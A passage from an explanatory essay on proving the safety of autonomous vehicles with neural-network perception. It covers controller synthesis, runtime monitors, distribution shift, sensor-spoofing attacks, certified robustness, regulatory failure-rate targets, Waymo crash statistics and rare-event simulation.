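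DeepDECS searches for such controllers automatically. It starts with a Markov chain with perfect perception, then adds the network's predictions and check results according to the confusion matrices, leaving the controller's probabilities of waiting as unknowns. For the robot, the tool tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used PRISM to calculate the collision risk and travel time for each combination. It kept the controllers that met the safety requirement and for which neither collision risk nor travel time could be reduced without increasing the other. Calinescu and colleagues proved that adding another check never makes the best available controllers worse, since a controller can ignore it.

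Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) reported in an earlier version, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, that using both checks gave the controllers closest to those with perfect perception. They found the same for a system that alerts inattentive drivers in partly automated cars, where the controller has to balance risk against nuisance. They also simulated the robot's journeys, and the results approached the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. The test data came from the same simulator, so the agreement supports the calculation but doesn't show that the error rates would hold in a real warehouse.

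### Acting on the riskiest possibility

Miao and colleagues change the estimate that the network passes to the controller, but leave the network and controller as they are. Their method considers all the true states that could have produced the estimate and gives the controller the riskiest one. If the network estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, but the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 metres, the controller acts as if it were 22.

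They proved that this keeps the vehicle safe under three conditions. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, the set must contain the true state, and any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The last condition is reasonable for following a car, because braking hard enough for a 22-metre gap is also hard enough for a 30-metre one. It is harder to meet for steering. If a car could be near either edge of its lane, the command that is safe at one edge takes it over the other. Miao and colleagues' lane-keeping example measures risk by distance from the centre, so equal distances to the left and right count as equally risky.

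The tests used the CARLA simulator and covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the networks' estimates, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the set did not always contain the true state. Another neural network, trained on about 5,000 examples, constructed the sets, which contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data.

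The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. The results may differ because each controller takes the car through different states.

Corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. In clear weather, where the correction wasn't needed, it still caused a delay of between 1% and 5%.

### Monitors that fail with the system they watch

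These methods all depend on assumptions that can stop being true during a journey. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) proposes a separate monitor for each assumption behind a safety proof. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption currently holds, and a formula combines these estimates into an overall confidence in the proof. For example, a proof might need two assumptions whose estimated probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.855. If their relationship is unknown, the probability is between 0.85 and 0.9.

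A monitor is least useful when it fails on the same inputs as the perception component. The confidence check in DeepDECS uses the output of the network it checks. In the published test results, the network missed 533 collision courses, and 180 of those misses, about a third, passed the check. The run-time guard for the taxiing aircraft could have a similar weakness because it uses activity inside the network.

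Ordinary tests can hide this problem. Suppose the braking car has a monitor that uses the same camera and catches 95% of short-range misses in clear air, but only 40% in fog. The engineers test it by deleting detections at random from ordinary driving data, a tenth of it recorded in fog, and find that it catches 89.5% of the deletions. Since the detector misses 5% of obstacles at short range, they expect about 0.5% of these obstacles to get past both the detector and the monitor. But 82% of the real misses happen in fog, so 2.5% actually get past both.

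In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022), Popov, Buerkle and colleagues at City, University of London and Intel calculated how perception errors and monitor failures affect safety over 9,100 hours of motorway driving. They used recordings of German traffic to estimate the frequency of hazards such as a car getting dangerously close. Hazards came about 18 seconds apart on average, so a car would encounter roughly 1.5 million over the 9,100 hours.

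They assumed that about one in 10,000 missed hazards leads to an accident. If perception misses one hazard in 10,000 and nothing else goes wrong, the probability of an accident over the whole period is almost 2%. With five misses in 10,000, it is about 8%. The safety monitor has to be far more reliable than perception. If it fails to prevent an accident for one in a million correctly perceived hazards, the probability of an accident exceeds 80%, because the car perceives nearly all of the 1.5 million hazards correctly and relies on the monitor each time.

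The model gives perception and the monitor separate failure rates and omits causes of failure that affect both. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that hazardous surroundings may be especially difficult for perception, and that missed hazards may differ from the rest. Suppose a tenth of missed hazards occur in conditions that also disable the monitor, and 1% of those misses lead to an accident. Using the paper's own numbers, with one miss in 10,000 hazards, the probability of an accident would rise from about 2% to about 15%.

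### The cost of stopping

A car can avoid most collisions with obstacles by braking after a single detection, but this has its own risks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05 at each of its three looks, it would brake needlessly on 14% of clear approaches. If it brakes only after two detections, this falls to 0.7%, but the probability of hitting an obstacle rises from 0.4% to about 10%. Uber faced the same trade-off when it delayed emergency braking in its Tempe test car.

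Popov and colleagues found that false alarms had almost no effect on safety, but they assumed, rather than estimated from data, that a false alarm leads to an accident at most once in 100,000 times. On a busy motorway, the risk could be much higher.

Whether braking is the safer choice also depends on how common obstacles are. Suppose hard braking causes a crash once in 10,000 times, and a car that continues after missing an obstacle at long range hits it with probability 0.01. If one approach in five has an obstacle, the probability that one is present after a non-detection is 0.095, so continuing has a crash risk of about 1 in 1,000 and braking is about ten times safer. If only one approach in 1,000 has an obstacle, the risk of continuing falls to about 4 in a million, and braking is more than twenty times as dangerous as continuing.

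Slowing down is often a good compromise because it gives the car more chances to detect an obstacle. One more look at short range would reduce the braking car's collision probability from 0.004 to 0.0002 if errors were independent. In fog, the probability would fall only from 0.26 to 0.11.

Some safety methods treat stopping as an action that is always available. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) does so for a walking robot that uses an AI model to recognise hazards such as wet floors. Its method reserves a third of the permitted risk for places where the robot might repeatedly miss the same hazard, and guarantees that 90% of journeys are safe if the estimates of the detection rate are right. In simulation, errors in measuring depth sometimes produced "ghost" obstacles that blocked a safe route. An indoor robot that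 stops for a ghost obstacle loses little more than time, but a car that does so in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee doesn't cover this danger either, because their models don't include what might happen to a vehicle after it stops.

Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying stopped. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. The car also relied on perception to choose this fallback action, so a model that treats the fallback as safe would omit the error that caused the dragging.

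## What if the world differs from the data, or an attacker causes the errors?

Suppose the braking car's engineers collect all their test images in a city that never has fog. At short range, the network misses the obstacle in 10 of 1,000 images, so with 95% confidence its miss rate is between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The car then moves to a city with fog on a tenth of its approaches. In fog, the network misses 41% of short-range obstacles. With the miss rates from the earlier fog example, the car's collision probability rises from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 38.

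The engineers' statistics were correct, but their confidence level covers only the conditions they sampled, which didn't include fog. Even a confidence level of 99.99% would raise the upper end of the range only to about 3%. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in the data and the conditions of use. Engineers who expect fog can add it to the model as a state, but they can't add a change they didn't anticipate.

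### Checking an old model in a new place

One check on such changes is the probability $1-\gamma$ that the verified model still fits the new environment. To calculate it, Peper and colleagues start with a prior, a probability distribution over the error rates that the new environment might have. Their prior is uniform, so it treats every combination of error rates as equally likely. They then update it with the new data. If perception can return $K$ different estimates in some state, and $n_i$ of the new observations gave estimate $i$, the updated distribution of the error rates $p$ is

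$$p \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1+n_1,\ \ldots,\ 1+n_K)$$

This posterior distribution is concentrated around the observed error rates, and more data makes it narrower. The method draws many random sets of error rates from it, and the fraction that fall inside the old model's ranges is the probability that the model fits in that state.

For the braking car, suppose the old ranges are known to hold in the new city at long and medium range, and the network misses 8 of 100 new short-range images. The result depends on how wide a range the engineers verified:

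| Verified range for the short-range miss rate | Probability that the new city fits | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02–0.10 | 0.69 | 0.015 |
| 0.02–0.15 | 0.97 | 0.0225 |

The wider range almost certainly covers the new city, but the collision probability that the engineers have to report is half as high again.

Peper and colleagues measured this trade-off on the simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint. They divided its surroundings into 576 square tiles, collected 200 estimates of the waypoint's position in each, and built an interval model with about 16,000 transitions. When they required higher confidence in the ranges, the fit improved and the guaranteed probability of success fell.

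They then added a constant offset to the agent's estimates to create ten shifted environments, and collected 1,000 runs in each. The agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the calculated fit was 0.0000 in all ten. The fit was at least 0.65 in the four environments without a shift, so any threshold between zero and 0.65 would have separated the two groups.

However, the test was easy. The smallest offset was 2.45, more than the distance of 2 at which the agent counts as having arrived. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they couldn't tell whether those environments were outside the model. Engineers would need the most help with these smaller offsets, because a change that makes half of all runs fail is obvious without a statistical method.

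The theorem requires the new error rates to fit in every state, but the reported fit is the median over all states. If the median over 100 tiles is 0.78, at least 50 tiles have a fit of 0.78 or less. The method treats tiles as independent, so the probability that all 100 fit is at most $0.78^{50}$, or about 4 in a million. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some tiles had a low fit only for lack of new data. The median works well as an alarm, but it can't serve as the $1-\gamma$ in the nested guarantee.

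The size of the tiles matters too:

| Tile width | Guaranteed probability of success | Median fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Every row uses the same agent and sensor. Large tiles make the model so vague about the agent's movements that the worst case is almost certain failure. The main experiment used the same tile width as the last row but guaranteed only 0.69 from the far corner, which is far lower, so the two tests presumably differed in some other setting, such as the starting point.

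Their other test used Mountain Car with noisy images. The model had 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and showed the same trade-off between fit and safety. The guarantee of 0.9991 applies to two starting points close to the goal, with the car already near its top speed. The car needs only a few steps from there, so the figure is little evidence of how it would do starting in the valley. The shifted environments were all in the waypoint task, so the method's ability to detect a shift in real or simulated images is untested.

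### Guarantees for every world within a stated distance

Engineers can also decide in advance how different the new conditions may be, and prove a guarantee for all conditions within that limit. They need a way to measure the difference. One common choice is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event $A$:

$$TV(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

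If the new city has fog on 12% of approaches instead of 10% and is otherwise identical, the distance is at most 0.02, so no event's probability can rise by more than 0.02. The braking car's collision probability, for instance, rises from 0.026 to 0.031.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply this idea to conformal prediction, using a result by Cauchois and colleagues. For $n$ past errors, a permitted failure probability of $\alpha$ and a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the bound is the error at position

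$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\varepsilon) \rceil$$

in the sorted list. With 999 past errors and a target of 95%, allowing a distance of 0.02 means using the 970th smallest error instead of the 950th. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 or more, the position is beyond the end of the list, and there is no bound at all. As Zhao and colleagues point out, more data can't fix this.

The permitted distance therefore has to be smaller than the permitted failure probability. For a guarantee of one failure in a million runs, the new conditions may differ from the old ones in fewer than one run in a million, and a change of city or season is unlikely to meet that limit. Even when the permitted failure probability is high, a small shift can take up much of it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a simulated aircraft had to stay above a minimum height with a target probability of 80%. They raised the standard deviation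 of the random variation in its height from 3 to 3.5 feet and used a distance of 0.142. The method reached the target only with the correction, which required using roughly the 94th percentile of past errors.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a distance that limits how much larger the errors can get. If no error grows by more than 0.1 metres, adding 0.1 metres to the old error bound keeps it valid, however small the permitted failure probability. This works well for a slight blur that affects every image but poorly for rare, large errors, because if the error on even one kind of image jumps by 5 metres, the distance becomes 5 metres.

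Rahaman and colleagues bound errors in predicting where other road users will go, but the statistics would be the same for perception errors. The vehicle measures a feature of its surroundings, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic errors to match. The vehicle calculates a bound from these and adds a margin for any remaining mismatch between synthetic and real errors. The researchers simulated a car passing two moving obstacles in ten environments, five of which the generative model had not seen in training. When the car planned its whole path in advance, it collided often with bounds from one fixed data set and sometimes with bounds from synthetic errors without the margin. With the margin, the car was almost perfectly safe, and the bounds met their 90% target in all ten environments. A car that replanned at every step avoided many of the collisions even when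 its bounds were wrong.

Engineers still have to choose the distance. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know it without prior knowledge of the new conditions. They suggest estimating it from a few runs in those conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions that have data, which engineers would have to judge for themselves. Zhao and colleagues treat the distance as a setting that engineers adjust to make the system more cautious. They estimated it from test data only to check that their algorithms worked. Engineers with enough new runs to show that the distance is below 0.01 could probably calculate a new bound from those runs alone, so the method is most useful when they have only a little new data. The confidence level doesn't include the chance that they chose too small a distance.

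Adaptive conformal prediction avoids the choice by adjusting the bound as new errors come in. According to *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), it can handle any shift but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. This guarantee holds only on average over time, so the bound could fail repeatedly just after the car drives into fog, as long as it holds often enough on the rest of the journey.

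Adjusting the safety margins changes how the vehicle behaves, which can itself cause a distribution shift (*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

### What published guarantees assume

A reader can judge whether a guarantee will survive a move only if its authors state what it assumes. The survey by Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin shows how often they do. Its 104 papers date from 2014 to 2024, with 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems while they run. Besides the 423 assumptions, the researchers extracted 321 guarantees. An assumption could have several labels, and the 637 labels divide as follows:

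| What the assumption is about | Share of labels | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematical model, including neural networks | 53.8% | 343 |
| Outside influences, such as other road users, faults and simulators | 19.0% | 121 |
| The physical system, including starting states and timing | 18.7% | 119 |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | 54 |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the 496 labels. Feasibility (whether a valid plan exists) had 19%, performance 18%, reliability 16% and robustness 11%. The rest were resilience, stability, timing and security. Security had only 1%, partly because the survey excluded security research.

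Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility and performance guarantees. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin had expected perception assumptions to be prominent for safety, because missed obstacles and misread lanes are obvious causes of accidents. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare for every type of guarantee. The three authors assigned the labels by hand and acknowledge that the categories have blurry boundaries. They also note that page limits may have led some researchers to omit assumptions they had considered.

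They recommend that researchers state the limits their guarantees depend on, such as the most sensor noise and delay the system can tolerate and the lowest acceptable detection rate for pedestrians, and show how the result changes as these limits are relaxed. An engineer in a new city would then know what to measure, which they could not learn from a 0.99 probability of safety alone.

### When someone chooses the errors

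An attacker, unlike fog, can choose to make the car miss an obstacle when that would do the most harm. The braking car misses 5% of obstacles at short range on average. If someone can make an obstacle invisible to its sensor, the miss rate for that obstacle is 100%, so the average over thousands of ordinary obstacles doesn't limit the risk.

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on real vehicles. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes using laser light to interfere with a moving vehicle's lidar so that real objects disappeared from its view. The researchers worked at night on a closed private road with a human driver, and kept to 5 kilometres per hour in this test to avoid damaging the site. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports attacks on the software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar data. The attacks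 caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three popular algorithms.

Surroundings with many distinctive features used to offer some protection against attacks on positioning, but Nagata, Koide and colleagues overcame this protection in city streets and indoors in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026). They also developed a defence that compares the lidar's position estimate with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a laser can't reach. Some attacks need no electronics. In experiments reported in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), ordinary mirrors made a driving system detect objects that weren't there or miss real ones.

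A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, describes a study in which some attacks using altered traffic signs always worked on a particular commercial sign-recognition system but did not carry over to others. One reason was that commercial systems remember where they have seen a sign.

Fooling a sensor does not always cause an accident. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how far each error would spread through the vehicle's software. For example, a false lidar reading may disappear when the software combines it with camera data. It remains difficult to make a modern lidar detect a fake object within 5 metres of the car. But a fake vehicle farther away can make the car brake hard if the software tracks it over many frames and predicts a collision.

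### Giving the attacker a budget

Nobody can assign a probability to an attacker's decisions, so the modeller represents them as non-deterministic choices, and the model checker finds the worst ones. The worst-case calculation for an interval model is similar, but it keeps the error rates inside the measured ranges, whereas an attacker can push them to 0 or 1.

An attacker without limits can always make the braking car crash, so the model needs a limit to give a useful answer. Suppose the attacker can block at most $b$ of the car's three looks. The model adds the number of blocks left to the state. If $m_s$ is the ordinary miss rate in state $s$ and $s'$ is the next state after a miss, the highest collision probability is

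$$x_{s,b} = \max\big(m_s\,x_{s',b},\ x_{s',b-1}\big)$$

for $b$ of at least 1. The first term is the risk if the attacker waits, and the second is the risk if the attacker blocks this look. With the original detection rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, the results are:

| Looks the attacker can block | Worst choice for the car | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.004 |
| 1 | Near | 0.08 |
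| 2 | Middle and near | 0.4 |
| 3 | All three | 1 |

Blocking a single look makes a collision 20 times as likely, because the attacker blocks the one on which the detector is normally most reliable. If the attacker chose the look at random, the average collision probability would be about 0.037.

A limit on which sensors the attacker can reach may be more useful. Suppose the car has two sensors with the same detection rates and independent errors, and it brakes if either detects the obstacle. Without an attack, it collides about once in 60,000 approaches. If the attacker can disable one sensor but can't affect the other, the car is back to one collision in 250 approaches. The collision rate is much higher, but the guarantee still has some value.

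Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin cite a safety proof by Yang and Ozay that uses another kind of limit. It allows any pattern of missing measurements, as long as at most $k$ are missing in every $m$ consecutive ones. The proof needs no probabilities and holds whether a fault or an attacker causes the losses, but it no longer applies if even one more measurement is missing than the limit allows.

All these models are pessimistic, and they add an assumption about the limit of what an attacker can do. The model checker's attacker knows the exact state of the car and never makes a mistake, which real attackers can't match. The limit usually comes from what attackers have managed so far, and the attack on positioning in city streets shows how quickly it can become outdated. The models also give a risk per attack. To convert that into a risk per hour, engineers would have to know how often attacks happen,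 and past figures are a poor guide because a method that works can spread to many attackers at once.

Zhao and colleagues treat a hostile drone in a swarm as a distribution shift. Total variation distance can cover an attacker who interferes with at most 1% of runs, because such interference changes the probability of any event by at most 1 percentage point. If the attacker interferes with every run, the distance can be as large as 1, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

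### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing puts a provable limit on what an attacker can achieve by changing an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, has the network classify all of them, and uses the most common answer. If one answer has a probability of at least $p$ under this noise, and $p$ is more than one half, then no change to the image smaller than

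$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. The method works because a small change to the image barely affects the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can't turn a large majority into a minority.

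The guarantee is probabilistic because the system has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an image "pedestrian". With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.993, so $R$ is about 0.62.

That is a very small change. Spread evenly over the 216,000 numbers in a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, it shifts each one by about a third of a brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a larger change. A sticker on a sign changes thousands of pixels, and a laser aimed at a lidar doesn't change the camera image.

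The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it can apply to a wrong answer, such as classifying a pedestrian as a shadow. And it covers only one image at a time. With a 0.1% chance of error per image, the union bound over 1,000 images reaches 100%, so it gives no guarantee for the journey. Engineers could raise the confidence for each image, but to certify the same $R$, the car would have to classify more noisy copies before it could act.

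To get a safety guarantee for the vehicle, engineers would have to put the certificate into a model of the closed loop. In that model, they could assume that changes smaller than $R$ don't affect the network's answer, but they would have to assume that an attacker who makes larger changes can choose the answer.

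## Can the failure rates that public roads demand be shown?

A car that hits one obstacle in 250 is too dangerous for public roads, but that doesn't settle how rare collisions must be. Some of the main standards and laws set a numerical limit, while others require the manufacturer to argue that the car is safe enough.

### Rules with numbers and rules without

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics, sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, such as a chip burning out. It grades each function by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where harm is possible, and how well a driver could keep control. Kölbl and Leue gave automated driving the strictest grade, ASIL D, partly because a driver may be unable to take over. The target for ASIL D is fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours, or $10^{-8}$ per hour. For the next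 two grades it is $10^{-7}$. The standard sets no target rate for design faults, including software bugs, on the assumption that engineers can eliminate them by testing and other checks. The targets therefore don't apply when a neural network misses a pedestrian while its hardware is working correctly.

ISO 21448 does cover that case, but has no universal target. The manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of injuries, and works out how much testing is needed to support it.

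*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. The vehicles must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that the overall risk must be no higher than with a human driver in comparable services and situations. A footnote in the 2022 text suggests an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accident data, and lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, treats the figure as an example and notes that the accident data behind it don't show how well competent and careful drivers do.

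Some rules in the same regulation allow no failures. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. A car that hits one such pedestrian in 1,000 breaks this rule, but it has about a 90% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests.

The United Nations based its rules for autonomous driving on argument rather than numbers. In June 2026 its forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions with the same technical foundation. One binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the EU members, while the other is a template that the United States, China and others may adopt (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).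 The binding version is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because on 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object.

Both versions require a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template has no quantitative performance requirements. One of the template's general requirements is that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", which nobody can prove for a moving vehicle. The standard for comparison is a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard, and no method would count as better than the others.

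A probabilistic guarantee can be part of the evidence in a safety case. The assessor then has to judge both the stated probability and the assumptions behind it.

### The zero-failure rule

The most direct evidence is a long record without failures. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of getting through $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ with 95% confidence, a clean record must have at most a 5% chance at that rate:

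$$e^{-\lambda T} \leq 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; T \geq \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The same reasoning gave the upper limit of about 1% for a detector that missed nothing in 300 images.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

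For the EU's indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, the rule gives 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour. A single car driving nonstop would need about 3,400 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would need eight months, but the public would be exposed to the risk during that time. If the true rate were ten times the limit, about 30 people would die in those eight months.

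A fleet that just meets the limit has only a 5% chance of completing the test without a death. To have an 80% chance, its death rate must be about one-thirteenth of the limit. One death raises the required distance from 3 to 4.7 times the inverse of the rate, and two deaths raise it to 6.3 times. After each software update, it is also unclear whether the old miles still count.

Butler and Finelli made the general case against such testing in 1993, with aircraft computers in mind. A computer that just meets a limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, still require enormous amounts of testing.

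Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record says about the future. If engineers start out with no idea of the failure rate and treat all values as equally plausible, then after $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run for a million hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another million. It has a 95% chance of lasting only about another 53,000 hours, a nineteenth of the time already tested. Anyone who is confident that it will last much longer must have grounds other than this testing.

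### Counting what engineers already know

Engineers usually have evidence besides road testing, such as the design, simulations and formal verification. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with road testing, but it needs a complete prior distribution over the possible failure rates. Nobody can justify the exact shape of that distribution around one failure in 100 million miles, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic.

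Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and other researchers later applied to autonomous vehicles, needs only part of the prior. Suppose the target is a rate of at most $p$. Before road testing, the engineers are confident with probability $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than some better value $\varepsilon$. Many distributions fit this description, and the method uses the least favourable one. When there have been no failures, that distribution puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the target is met is at least

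$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

For Kalra and Paddock's target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with $\varepsilon$ at a tenth of that, the formula gives these distances:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most a tenth of the target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
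| 10% | 524 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required distance by almost three quarters. With weak prior evidence, the method needs more miles than the zero-failure rule because it accounts for the engineers' doubts.

Justifying the 90% is the difficult step. A verification result could support it, but a 99% confidence level for the error rates does not justify 99% confidence in the car, because the engineers also have to allow for the chance that the model omits something important.

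The method also gives zero confidence in the target after a failure, because the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ on a failure rate of zero, at which the failure could not have happened. To avoid this, the engineers have to name a lowest believable failure rate as well, and the result depends on their choice.

### What the driverless miles show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. It publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same cities. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, leaves out freeways, and adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Over the full distance, the published rates correspond to these approximate counts:

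| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Even for the rarest of these outcomes, Waymo had three crashes where an average human driver would have had 58. If the human rate is correct, the upper 95% limit on Waymo's rate is still about 86% below it.

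The human rates are less certain than the counts suggest, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate either way. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys.

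A peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles that involved the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. That study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

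Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it had none there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two on average over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time.

There is still too little data on deaths. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and at the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. The zero-failure rule also no longer applies. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count the crash. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 580 million.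 Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet is adding roughly 50 million per quarter and could reach 435 million in the first half of 2027.

A national death rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo's fleet because it includes rural roads and motorways. Quartz reports a similar objection from analysts, that the vehicles travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The fleet also drove its miles over several years, while the software was changing. Those miles are good evidence that the company has run a safe service in these cities, but weaker evidence that a later version of the software would be safe in a city with snow.

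None of these records separates misperception from other causes. The largest group of Waymo's injury crashes is front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. There were 88 of these, about half the number expected with human drivers. Some could involve a Waymo that braked for something that wasn't there, but the totals don't show whether any did.

### Simulating until something goes wrong

Simulators can cover distances that fleets can't. Statistical model checking runs a simulation many times and counts how many runs violate the safety formula. It can report a confidence interval for the violation rate, or use a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is clear. The simulation can include the actual controller and network, and the number of possible states doesn't matter. However, each run needs a definite value for everything in it. A model checker would find the worst case over an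 open choice such as the weather, but with simulation the engineers have to supply probabilities or search for the worst case themselves.

Rare failures are the main difficulty. If the failure probability is $p$, the typical relative error after $N$ runs is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Engineers need about 100 million runs to estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10%. At ten seconds per run, one computer would take 32 years.

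Importance sampling runs the simulation under an altered probability model that makes failures common, then weights each run to correct for the change. Each run's weight is its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

The braking car misses the obstacle with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05 at its three looks. Suppose the engineers raise all three to 0.8. A run with three misses then has the weight

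$$\frac{0.4}{0.8} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.05}{0.8} = 0.0078$$

| In 1,000 runs | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of collisions | 4 | 512 |
| Weight of each collision | 1 | 0.0078 |
| Average estimate | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Typical relative error | 50% | 3% |

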